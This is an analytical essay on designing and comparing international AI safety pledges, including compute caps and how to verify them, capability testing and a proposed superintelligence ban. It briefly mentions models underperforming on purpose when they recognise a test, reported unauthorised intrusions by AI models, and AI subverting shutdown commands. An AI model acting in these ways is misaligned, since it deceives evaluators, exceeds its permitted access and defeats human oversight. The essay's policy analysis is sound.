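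Nuclear safety experts try to keep people from being punished for reporting mistakes. The IAEA principles encourage staff to admit errors and treat near misses as experience others can learn from. American aviation goes further. NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it promptly.

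A pledge can apply the same idea to states by setting a maximum only for harms that are hard to hide, such as deaths, and separately requiring that lesser incidents be reported, with no limit on their number. A government that received forty reports after years of receiving five would not have broken its pledge, and the increase might only mean that companies had started reporting incidents they used to keep to themselves.

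## Pledging limits on capability and computing power

A government that cannot calculate the chance of a disaster can still limit the models that might cause one. It could pledge that no developer in its country will build a model above a stated level of capability, or train one with more than a stated amount of computation. Testers can already measure some capabilities, and engineers can count computation. Both measures are less directly tied to preventing harm than a level of risk is, because a weak model can do harm if someone misuses it, and a strong one may never do any.

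### A limit, a cap and an alarm

Promises with similar numbers can commit a government to quite different things. In these examples the figures are again invented:

1. Capability limit: "No model in our country will complete the signatories' network attack simulation in more than one attempt in twenty."
2. Compute cap: "No developer in our country will use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model."
3. Consultation threshold: "If a model in our country completes the simulation in more than one attempt in twenty, we will tell the other signatories within seven days and meet them within thirty."

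A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. The compute cap is an outcome pledge like the capability limit, but it uses computation as a proxy for capability. The consultation threshold is a process pledge that prohibits nothing, so a government could hold the meeting and leave the model on sale. The Call for Control's proposal to convene states when AI reaches capability thresholds is also a process pledge. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold that triggers duties but is not a cap. A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model must notify the European Commission and normally take extra safety measures, but may still sell the model.

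Military exercises in Europe have had reporting thresholds for decades. Under the Vienna Document, states tell each other at least 42 days ahead about exercises with 9,000 troops or more, and invite observers if there are 13,000 or more. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise. By that count they had to notify other states but not invite observers, though NATO said afterwards that far more troops had taken part. A threshold for AI capability or computing power would give governments and developers the same reason to report a figure just below it.

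### Measuring what a model can do

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, in which an AI model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It shows unusually clearly how much a score depends on the way testers run the model, although it does not test for anything dangerous. ARC Prize's *Results*, from the non-profit foundation behind the benchmark, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra reached this score only with a special setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. If a pledge had prohibited models that score above 80%, whether this one was legal would have depended on which setup the pledge meant.

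ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups, using the model's predecessor. In the standard one, every company's model gets the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup uses features that the developer built for its own model, which preserve its hidden reasoning between steps and compress long histories. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did before acting:

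| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model scored from 17.5% to 99.9% without being retrained between runs. OpenAI had made a similar point in July in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* summarises the disagreement that followed. OpenAI held that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical setup, and ARC Prize replied that only a standard setup allows a fair comparison between companies.

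Both scores are correct, but a pledge about danger needs the higher one, because if customers can buy the model with its adapted features, criminals can too. The standard score is still worth recording because it lets states compare models from different developers.

The signatories would therefore have to fix a test protocol in advance, and ARC Prize's testing policy is a useful template. ARC Prize keeps the scored tasks private, publishes each model's settings, discloses any tools used, and counts a single run rather than an average. The policy also limits spending to $10,000 per run, yet ARC Prize lists costs of about $17,000 to $50,000 for GPT-6 Astra's results. Such an exception does no harm on a public leaderboard, but in an agreement between rivals, one side could use it to dispute a result. The protocol should therefore name who may grant exceptions.

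Secret tasks also need replacing. ARC Prize has to send its tasks to the developers' servers, and it accepts that some may leak over time even though the companies agree not to keep the data. It therefore releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. Signatories who did the same would have to show that the new tasks were as hard as the old ones. Otherwise the limit would rise or fall without anyone deciding to change it.

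Testing once a year would be too slow. On the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. A government with a 50% limit would have seen scores go from far below it to well above it in one release.

Even a strict protocol shows only what a model did, which may be less than the most it could do. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built a system around an open-source model and compressed it to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The system tests its guesses about a game in short bursts and saves confirmed rules and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition, which Frieder attributes to a combination of many design and training choices. An institute that tested only the bare model would learn little about what a skilled user could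 add to it later.

A test can miss a model's ability by chance. By the rule of three, testers would need sixty failed attacks in a row to be 95% confident that a model succeeds less than one time in twenty. Even a success rate that low could matter, because a criminal who tries a hundred times needs only one success. A model might also do badly on purpose if it recognises the test. A sensible protocol would set the legal limit well below the level that worries the signatories, and give testers time to try to raise the model's score.

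Such a test is also too late for a government that wants to stop developers from creating a dangerous model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit training by capability, but argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They use computation as a proxy for capability because developers can estimate it in advance.

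### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. They wrote a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its first article prohibits developing artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". That would be a poor place to look for a breach, since a conclusive test would leave nobody to read the results. The working limits are therefore in FLOP:

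| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, and only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the draft's commentary places near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that much to train. California's incident reporting duties begin at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap, and many had published the weights. The draft restricts only large modifications to those models and lets people keep using them, because nobody could recall every copy.

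Developers can make each operation less demanding by storing numbers with fewer digits. The draft counts either the raw operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the total by switching formats.

To enforce the cap, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Each state would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities. In that time it would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, which it would then update at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until the coalition's technical body had certified their destruction.

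The treaty sets the register's limit at 16 H100 chips. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and about two years of continuous running to reach the 10²⁴ cap. A laboratory below the limit would therefore be too slow to break the cap, unless it secretly linked its chips to others. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, which keeps most private individuals out of the register.

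The researchers call these numbers their best guesses and say that political will for the agreement does not yet exist. They accept that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They therefore propose adopting it in stages, from confidence-building and transparency measures between states to the full restrictions. A drafter who supports the idea but needs a text governments could sign next year might begin with the register alone, since it limits nobody's research and every later stage depends on it. Negotiators would have to state what triggers the next stage, or the process could easily stop at the first.

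### Checking a compute cap

A numerical cap is hard to check without an agreed way to measure compliance. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons. During the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while scientists argued about how to convert seismic readings into kilotons. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on ways to measure large explosions at the test site.

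For AI, a verifier has to find the chips and then establish how their owners use them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) survey the options. Both assume that a well-resourced state may be trying to cheat. Such a state might hide chips, spread a training run over several sites or disguise it as ordinary work.

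Finding chips is the easier task. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the few factories that make them, because satellites may not recognise a secret data centre and several small centres can work together as one. Inspectors can visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Governments could do this now if they let the inspectors in. A newer idea is to locate a chip by timing its replies to servers around the world, since the delay shows roughly how far away it is. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, so the method needs chips that resist tampering much better than current ones do.

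To find out what known chips are doing, a verifier can use compute accounting, which resembles a financial audit. A data centre lists its jobs and the chip-hours each one took. The verifier checks some of the entries and works out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a prohibited run. At an H100's top speed, reaching the draft agreement's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours. That is about 4% of the 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month at a data centre with 10,000 such chips, or 0.4% at one with 100,000. Chips run below top speed in real training, so a prohibited run would need more hours, but the verifier would still have to be very accurate.

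Checking the entries is difficult because the jobs are commercial or military secrets. One method is to repeat small parts of a declared job in a separate data centre that both sides trust, and see whether the results match. No such centre exists yet. Another is to attach devices that intercept the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure electricity use, and compare the readings with the declared work. According to Scher and Thiergart, power readings alone would probably not convince a suspicious rival, because a determined state could make one kind of work look like another.

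A simpler approach is to make large-scale training impractical. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that only answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but limit the group's connection to everything else. The group could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would be enough, provided inspectors have physical access. At the draft agreement's scale, however, the restriction would not replace accounting, because 128 H100s at full speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their own in about three months.

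| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, chip counts and cameras | Declared chips are still where the owner says | Available, with access to the sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work | Someone is hiding chips or a training run | Available, but nobody knows how reliably they would work |
| Restricted connections between groups of chips | A group cannot easily join a larger training run | Probably close, with minor changes and physical access |
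| Network taps and power sensors | Declared jobs match what the chips did | Needs development and testing, and trusted data centres |
| Location and workload proofs built into chips | Where a chip is and what it ran | Needs years of development and much stronger security |

Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about verification. They describe six largely independent layers, three that rely on people and three that rely on devices in or near the chips, and outline a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. But they expect that states could get around the device-based layers until research makes substantial progress. For now, a verifier would depend mostly on inspectors and informants, as arms control often has.

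Baker and colleagues' proposals also suit a higher cap better than a low one, because they deal with projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100s at full speed for three months would perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly forty times the draft agreement's cap. A system that reliably caught projects of that size could still miss a much smaller run that broke the agreement. A lower cap requires monitoring more sites and detecting smaller discrepancies.

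Capability limits need some of the same technology, because a developer could submit for testing a weaker model than the one it sells. Some existing chips have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved. A verifier could use it to confirm that the tested weights match the deployed ones without either side seeing the other's secrets. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

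### How a fixed cap loosens

A cap on training computation that is set correctly at first will become too high over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap after *t* years matches one that would have needed 3ᵗ times as much computation when the cap was set, or 27 times as much after three years.

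To hold ability constant, the coalition would have to divide the cap by three every year. The same applies to the size of the chip cluster it has to register. Starting from the draft agreement's figures:

| Years after signing | Equivalent of a run at the original cap | Cap that would hold ability constant | Cluster to register, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.3 |
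| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 0.6 |

On this estimate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the original cap after one year. After three years, the register would have to include individual chips, and a few years later perhaps ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which is probably its most controversial part. Without that restriction, the coalition would have to keep extending inspections to smaller machines or accept increasingly capable models.

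The threefold figure is uncertain. Its source, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to fourteen months. Over three years, that range implies a 6-fold to nearly 150-fold improvement. The paper's data end in 2023, so negotiators should ask for a newer estimate before they write any rate into a treaty.

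Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A cap on training also doesn't cover computation used after training. For example, GPT-6 Astra's standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 38.6% to 62.7% when it reasoned at maximum instead of medium effort.

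The draft lets the head of the coalition's technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it, so either country can restore the looser cap by doing nothing. A drafter who worries more about the cap becoming too loose over time than about it being too strict should reverse that default, with a clause such as "The cap will fall by two-thirds on 1 January each year unless the signatories agree on another figure." If research slowed, the signatories could vote to keep the old figure.

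The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers a middle way. A two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the change binds every party without new ratification. The United States and China may not accept being outvoted on AI, but they could agree that the technical body will publish a new efficiency estimate every six months and recommend a cap. The body could gather its own evidence by testing models trained just below the cap. If those models approached a capability the signatories wanted to prevent, the cap would already be too high, whatever the average efficiency trend.

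### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a US law banning superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered the bill on 23 September. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse when the new Congress begins in early January, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. The bill is domestic legislation and not a pledge to other governments, but it would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Its definitions could easily reappear in such an agreement.

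*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and review processes in place. People who tried to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

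Critics object that the bill would ban technology people already use. Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, existing AI has the traits the bill would prohibit. Some evidence supports him. The sponsors' summary lists subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks as examples of dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic has reported that its models broke into outside systems without permission. However, the summary says the agency would supervise the removal of a dangerous capability, but the destruction of a superintelligent system. On that reading, a model that broke into a network would need correction, but the break-in alone would not make it illegal.

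The wording about human performance is harder to defend. GPT-6 Astra, on its adapted setup, used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. A prosecutor could cite that as evidence that the model exceeds human performance. The company's lawyers could answer that one set of games is not a broad range of tasks, and quote ARC Prize, which said it was not calling the model artificial general intelligence. The summary gives no test, score or number of tasks to settle this. The phrase about easy modification adds uncertainty, because a developer would also have to predict what others could turn its model into.

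The sponsors may not mind if the bill covers some existing systems, since they want to pause advanced development anyway. But a developer who could go to prison needs to know whether a training run is legal before starting it, and another government would need to know what it was promising to prohibit. The draft agreement's definition of superintelligence is just as hard to test. Scher and colleagues deal with this by presuming that anyone who breaks the numerical limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to prove the breach. Congress could add a similar presumption to the bill, with a compute limit that the new agency must review every six months and a published list of test scores that a model must stay below.

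## Comparing the pledges of different states

Suppose three states, with invented figures, pledge public money for AI safety and agree on what counts as safety spending. State A has a GDP of $20 trillion, companies on its territory spend $200 billion a year on frontier AI, and it pledges $300 million a year. State B has a GDP of $3 trillion and $5 billion of frontier spending, and pledges $150 million. State C has a GDP of $0.5 trillion and no frontier developers, and pledges $30 million.

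| Measure | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum per year | $300 million | $150 million | $30 million | A, B, C |
| Share of GDP | 0.0015% | 0.005% | 0.006% | C, B, A |
| Share of frontier spending | 0.15% | 3% | No value | B, A |

Each state comes first on one line, so each could truthfully tell its voters that it leads the other two.

### What each denominator assumes

The denominator is the quantity by which a pledge is divided to adjust for a state's size or role, and each choice of denominator rests on an idea of fairness. The plain sum, which has no denominator, is useful for knowing what the money will buy, because a testing laboratory needs the same chips whether a rich or a poor country pays for them.

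Dividing by GDP reflects ability to pay, while dividing by frontier spending reflects responsibility, on the view that states whose companies create the risk, and which tax those companies, should pay most to control it. *Fairness conceptions and self-determined mitigation ambition under the Paris Agreement* examines both principles in climate policy, along with a third, rights or needs. Total GDP is a poor measure of need. C's GDP per person would be $100,000 if it had 5 million people, but only $5,000 if it had 100 million, in which case it may have more urgent uses for $30 million.

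A would have to pledge $1 billion a year to match B's pledge as a share of GDP, but $6 billion a year to match it as a share of frontier spending.

*Alternative Metrics for Comparing Domestic Climate Change Mitigation Efforts* (Aldy and Pizer, 2016) proposes four tests for a measure of climate effort. It should capture the whole effort, use observable data, let outsiders repeat the calculation, and apply to as many countries as possible. Share of GDP does well on the last three. Share of frontier spending does worse, because companies rarely publish their spending by country and the share is undefined for C, which has no frontier spending. A league table should therefore neither put C last nor give it full marks. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a data centre in B owned by a company from A counts towards A or B.

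Differences in local prices complicate comparisons of sums pledged in different currencies. Aldy and Pizer show that in 2012 China emitted about five times as much carbon dioxide per dollar of GDP as the United States at market exchange rates, but only about 60% more after adjusting for local prices. If salaries in C are half those in A, C's $30 million hires as many researchers as $60 million would in A, but buys only as many chips as $30 million would there.

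### Two promises to test models

Suppose states A and B both promise to test models before release, and the same 20 frontier models reach both markets each year. A tests all 20 for two weeks each through the customer interface, and cannot block a release. B tests only the four most capable models, but spends three months on each, sees the developer's internal records and can block the release.

*Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* grades the depth of audits on four levels of assurance. At level 1, auditors work for a few weeks or months and largely take the company's word, so they can miss model abilities that only skilled prompting brings out. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves and check that the model they examined is the one in use. Level 3 requires full access over several years and would catch most concealment. Level 4 should withstand well-resourced attempts to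 cheat, but it does not appear feasible today.

A's tests are roughly at level 1 and B's at level 2. The proposal's very uncertain estimates put a level 1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit at $1 million or more. A would therefore pay $6 million to $12 million for its twenty tests and B at least $4 million for its four, so A's shallower programme could easily cost more.

Even with an agreed scale for depth, neither A's pledge nor B's is clearly stronger, because A covers more models while B tests more thoroughly and can act on what it finds. If only the four most capable models could do serious harm, B misses little. If the danger comes from a cheap model whose safeguards are easy to remove, only A will have tested it. B's pledge would be clearly stronger only if it also at least matched A's coverage. C has no testers, but it could promise to keep out any model that B blocks,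 which might protect its people better than tests by a new and inexperienced institute.

### A common reporting template

The Paris signatories agreed to publish their findings in a standardised format "to ensure comparability", according to Government.nl's copy of the declaration, but did not say what the format should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a good starting point for such a format. It provides a checklist and a three-page template, written in consultation with 23 experts, for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. The checklist assesses how clearly a report describes a test, not whether the test is good.

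Voluntary reporting has been patchy. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations? (2025)* checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. Many details were reported inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports. A template for states should therefore make its main fields compulsory. It should also record which models were not tested and what the government could do about the results, which STREAM does not cover because it describes only the test itself.

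| What each state records | Why the comparison needs it |
|---|---|
| Frontier models on the market, models tested, and how the state chose them | "We tested four models" could mean all of them or a fifth |
| Exact version tested, and whether customers get the same one | The developer may change the model after the test |
| Safeguards switched on or off | A low score may reflect the safeguards, which users might get around |
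| Testers' access and time | Two weeks with the public interface and three months with internal records are different tests |
| Prompts, tools, scoring method and number of runs | Different settings can produce very different scores |
| Human comparison group | "Better than an expert" depends on the expert |
| Result that would have caused concern, set in advance | Otherwise a state can call any score acceptable |
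| Days between the result and the release | A result that arrives on release day cannot influence the decision |
| Legal powers, and how the state used them | B can block a release, but may never have done so |

*Evaluation Cards (2026)* adds a useful question for comparing reports, namely which choices of data, prompts, scoring and access the testers standardised to make the comparison fair. Two institutes can fill in every field of the template and still have run tests too different to compare, but the completed templates would at least show this.

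Some fields will contain details that could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving these details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body. A and B could have their institutes do this for each other.

### The same limit for everyone

The same outcome commitment can affect some states far more than others. Suppose A, B and C all promise that no developer on their territory will build a model above a stated capability, and that this limit makes a tenth of frontier spending pointless. Companies in A would drop $20 billion of projects a year, about 67 times what A pledged in money, while companies in B would drop $500 million. C would lose nothing because it has no developers.

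The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, has a similar imbalance. Its members are legally bound never to possess nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, so no member has had to dismantle a warhead to comply.

C's promise becomes more valuable once A keeps its own, because some of A's developers might look for another country to work in and C has agreed not to take them. A could reasonably credit C for that, but it would be odd to say the two states had made the same sacrifice.

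Targets measured from a baseline can also be unequal, because a state may have already met its target when it makes the pledge. Russia's greenhouse gas emissions in 2012 were 32% below their 1990 level, mainly because its economy changed greatly after the Cold War. Aldy and Pizer point out that emissions had risen by 12% since 1997. Climate Econometrics' *Smoke and Mirrors* (2019) likewise uses a later baseline to assess Russia's Paris Agreement pledge to cut emissions by 25–30% from 1990 levels by 2030. Measured from 2005, the pledge is an increase of 8.7–16.6%. Canada, where emissions had grown since 1990, measured its cut from 2005, which made the cut look larger.

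A pledge to halve the number of times AI models break into outside systems from its 2026 level could be just as lenient. Developers disclosed several such intrusions that year, and the number might halve in 2027 without any new policy.

### No exchange rate between the forms

Comparison becomes harder still if A pledges only money, B only testing and C only a limit on capability. To put these pledges on one scale, somebody would have to decide that, say, one deep test is worth $2 million of research, but nobody can calculate how much either lowers the risk from AI. Climate negotiators can convert methane emissions into their carbon dioxide equivalent because scientists can calculate how much each gas warms the planet.

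Any fixed rate would be wrong, because an institute probably learns less from its twentieth test of similar models than from its first, and money for testers achieves more in a country where they have a right to see the models. Adding the forms together can also count the same effort twice, since B may pay for its tests out of its $150 million.

Cost is the most attractive common unit for comparing pledges, and Aldy and Pizer consider it the best measure of effort on climate. But by this measure, a wasteful policy counts as more effort. They cite estimates that Germany's support for wind power cost €62 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, while its support for solar power cost more than €500. The solar programme would therefore count as over eight times as much effort per tonne. For AI, estimating the cost of a capability limit would also require guesses about products that nobody built.

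There are three ways to compare pledges when one form can't be converted into another. The most cautious is to compare only pledges of the same form, such as money with money and tests with tests. An auditor who has to defend every figure should probably do this. However, this method can't compare states that each chose a different form, and a state could avoid comparison by choosing a form that no other state uses.

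Another option is to publish a profile of each state, with several measures side by side and no total:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money per year | $300 million | $150 million | $30 million |
| Share of GDP | 0.0015% | 0.005% | 0.006% |
| Share of frontier spending | 0.15% | 3% | No value |
| Testing | 20 of 20 models, level 1, no power to block | 4 of 20 models, level 2, can block | Keeps out models that B blocks |
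| Frontier spending subject to the capability limit | $200 billion | $5 billion | None at present |

Climate researchers have compared states' pledges by several measures for years. C2ES's *Common Metrics* converts the major economies' pledges for 2020 into four measures: change in emissions from 1990, from 2005 and from business as usual, and change in emissions per unit of GDP from 2005. Pizer, Aldy and Akimoto's *Comparing Emissions Mitigation Efforts across Countries* offers a template for reviewing effort before and after the fact, and applies it to China, the European Union and the United States. Economists likewise judge an economy by its growth, unemployment and interest rates together.

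Profiles work best if the states agree on the rows before they write their pledges. Pauw et al. (2018) found that climate negotiators had given countries little guidance on format, and that the resulting pledges varied in scope and often lacked detail. A profile does not show which state is doing the most overall. Some newspapers will add up the rows to rank the states, so the publisher should explain why it has not done so.

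States can also negotiate equivalence case by case. In November 2014 the United States offered to cut its emissions by 26–28% from 2005 levels by 2025, while China offered to peak its emissions around 2030 and to get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. No formula makes those promises equal, but the two governments were willing to announce them together. Similarly, state A might accept a capability limit if B paid for a shared laboratory and C agreed to turn away developers leaving A.

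The result of such a bargain depends partly on who needs it more, and it is little guide to what a fourth state should offer. Bargaining also takes time, since agreement between every pair of the nine governments on the Dutch list of Paris signatories would require 36 separate negotiations. It would be sensible to publish profiles for all states and reserve bargaining for the few with large developers, whose negotiators can then start from the profiles.

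### Counting kept pledges

Comparing the percentage of pledges each state or agreement fulfils requires usable data on completion, which many international initiatives lack. The Open Government Partnership, in which governments write reform plans with civil society groups, attempted such a comparison in 2023. Its study, by Raj and Foti, set out to compare the partnership's record with those of 18 other international initiatives, on subjects from corruption to endangered species. Only seven of the 19, including the partnership itself, had usable data. Most of the others published written reports, and requests for the underlying data largely failed.

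The available rates range from 99.56%, for countries that removed lead from petrol, to 0% for the Paris Agreement, but they measure different things. The Paris figure measures whether countries' efforts are enough to keep warming below 2°C, so a country could do everything in its own plan and still count as a failure. The 86.5% rate for the convention on trade in endangered species measures whether countries have the required laws and scientific procedures in place, regardless of whether poaching has fallen.

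The partnership's own figures show the same gap within one set of pledges. Its members complete 64% of their commitments, but only about one in five shows real-world results during the assessment period. Raj and Foti therefore warn against unqualified comparisons between initiatives that measure results and those that mostly measure procedures. They draw no firm conclusions about which designs work because they have only seven cases, and their organisation has an interest in looking good. It is easier to confirm that data are missing, because anyone can look for them.

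Governments that want to compare the completion of AI pledges later should decide at the start who will record completion and what counts as complete for each pledge. They should publish these decisions as downloadable data.

### Making a fair comparison

*Entry points for assessing ‘fair shares’ in national mitigation contributions* (Pelz et al., 2025) sets out the decisions behind a country's claim that its climate target is fair. The steps below adapt those decisions to AI and test a claim by A that $300 million is its fair share.

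1. **State the idea of fairness.** A says that countries should contribute according to their ability to pay.
2. **Say what they are sharing.** The three states estimate that the necessary testing and research will cost $1 billion a year.
3. **Choose a rule and public data.** They divide the cost in proportion to GDP, using the World Bank's latest figures.
4. **Apply the rule to everyone.** A's share is $851 million, B's is $128 million and C's is $21 million.
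5. **Work out what the claim leaves to others.** If A pays only $300 million, B and C have to find $700 million. That is 0.02% of their combined GDP, about 13 times A's rate.
6. **Repeat the calculation with another denominator.** Divided by frontier spending, A's share is $976 million, B's is $24 million and C's is zero.

By either denominator, A has pledged far less than its share, while B and C have each pledged more than theirs. If the two denominators had led to different results, the honest course would have been to publish both.

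Unfair comparisons often fail to consider what would happen if every state reasoned the same way. Around the time of the Paris Agreement, countries submitted 163 climate plans that explained, with varying care, why their targets were fair, and none of the plans considered this. A state may also compare its pledge only with its own goals. Pelz et al. quote a plan that called its target fair because it required deeper cuts than a straight-line path to the country's own goal of net-zero emissions by 2050.

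Readers should also be suspicious of a single measure that ranks its publisher first, an unexplained baseline year, or a league table that compares A with C without mentioning that C has no developers. None of these proves bad faith. *Fairness conceptions and self-determined mitigation ambition under the Paris Agreement* looked for but did not find signs that countries strategically favour the principle that would give them the largest share of emissions.

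Independent researchers can also make mistakes when comparing pledges. One study concluded that countries whose people knew more about climate change set stricter targets for the Paris Agreement. Rowan (2019), in *Pitfalls in comparing Paris pledges*, repeated the analysis with measures that accounted for how each country had framed its target, and the data no longer supported that conclusion.

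## Judging whether a kept pledge lowers risk

A state can keep every AI pledge it has made without lowering the risk. The history of whaling shows that compliance can do little to reduce harm.

### Whaling within the quota

Under a 1946 treaty, the International Whaling Commission set a yearly limit on the Antarctic catch. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) reports that the member states fully observed the quotas, yet the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

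The commission made this worse by counting the catch in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale equalled two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. These ratios were based on how much oil each species yields, not on how many whales of each species remained, so a fleet could stay within the limit while hunting the rarest ones. In the 1962/63 season the fleets complied with the quota, catching only about three-quarters of it, because they could not find enough whales.

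Compliance was worse than Chayes and Chayes could have known. Later in 1993, Russian scientists began to disclose that Soviet fleets had killed about 180,000 more whales over three decades than they reported. The unreported catches hastened the collapse, but the legal quotas were too high even without them. In the early 1960s, scientists appointed by the commission had used the reported catches to work out how much whaling the populations could sustain, and advised much lower limits.

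A drafter of AI pledges could easily choose an equally bad unit, such as the number of models tested. A government that promises to test forty models a year can keep that promise by testing forty small, harmless ones.

### Easy promises

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) imagine a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make about the same small number of mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

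States rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may show only that they promised little. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep an agreement is, meaning how much it requires states to change what they would otherwise have done. The 1979 SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the number of missile launchers and bombers but left room for 50–70% more nuclear weapons. Most of the early cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol.

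Deeper promises are more tempting to break, so they need stronger enforcement. In the researchers' model of two countries that cut their tariffs, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The researchers also find this pattern in rules on oil pollution from ships. Between 1954 and 1978, tankers discharged three to thirty times as much oil as the law allowed. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and almost every owner complied, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

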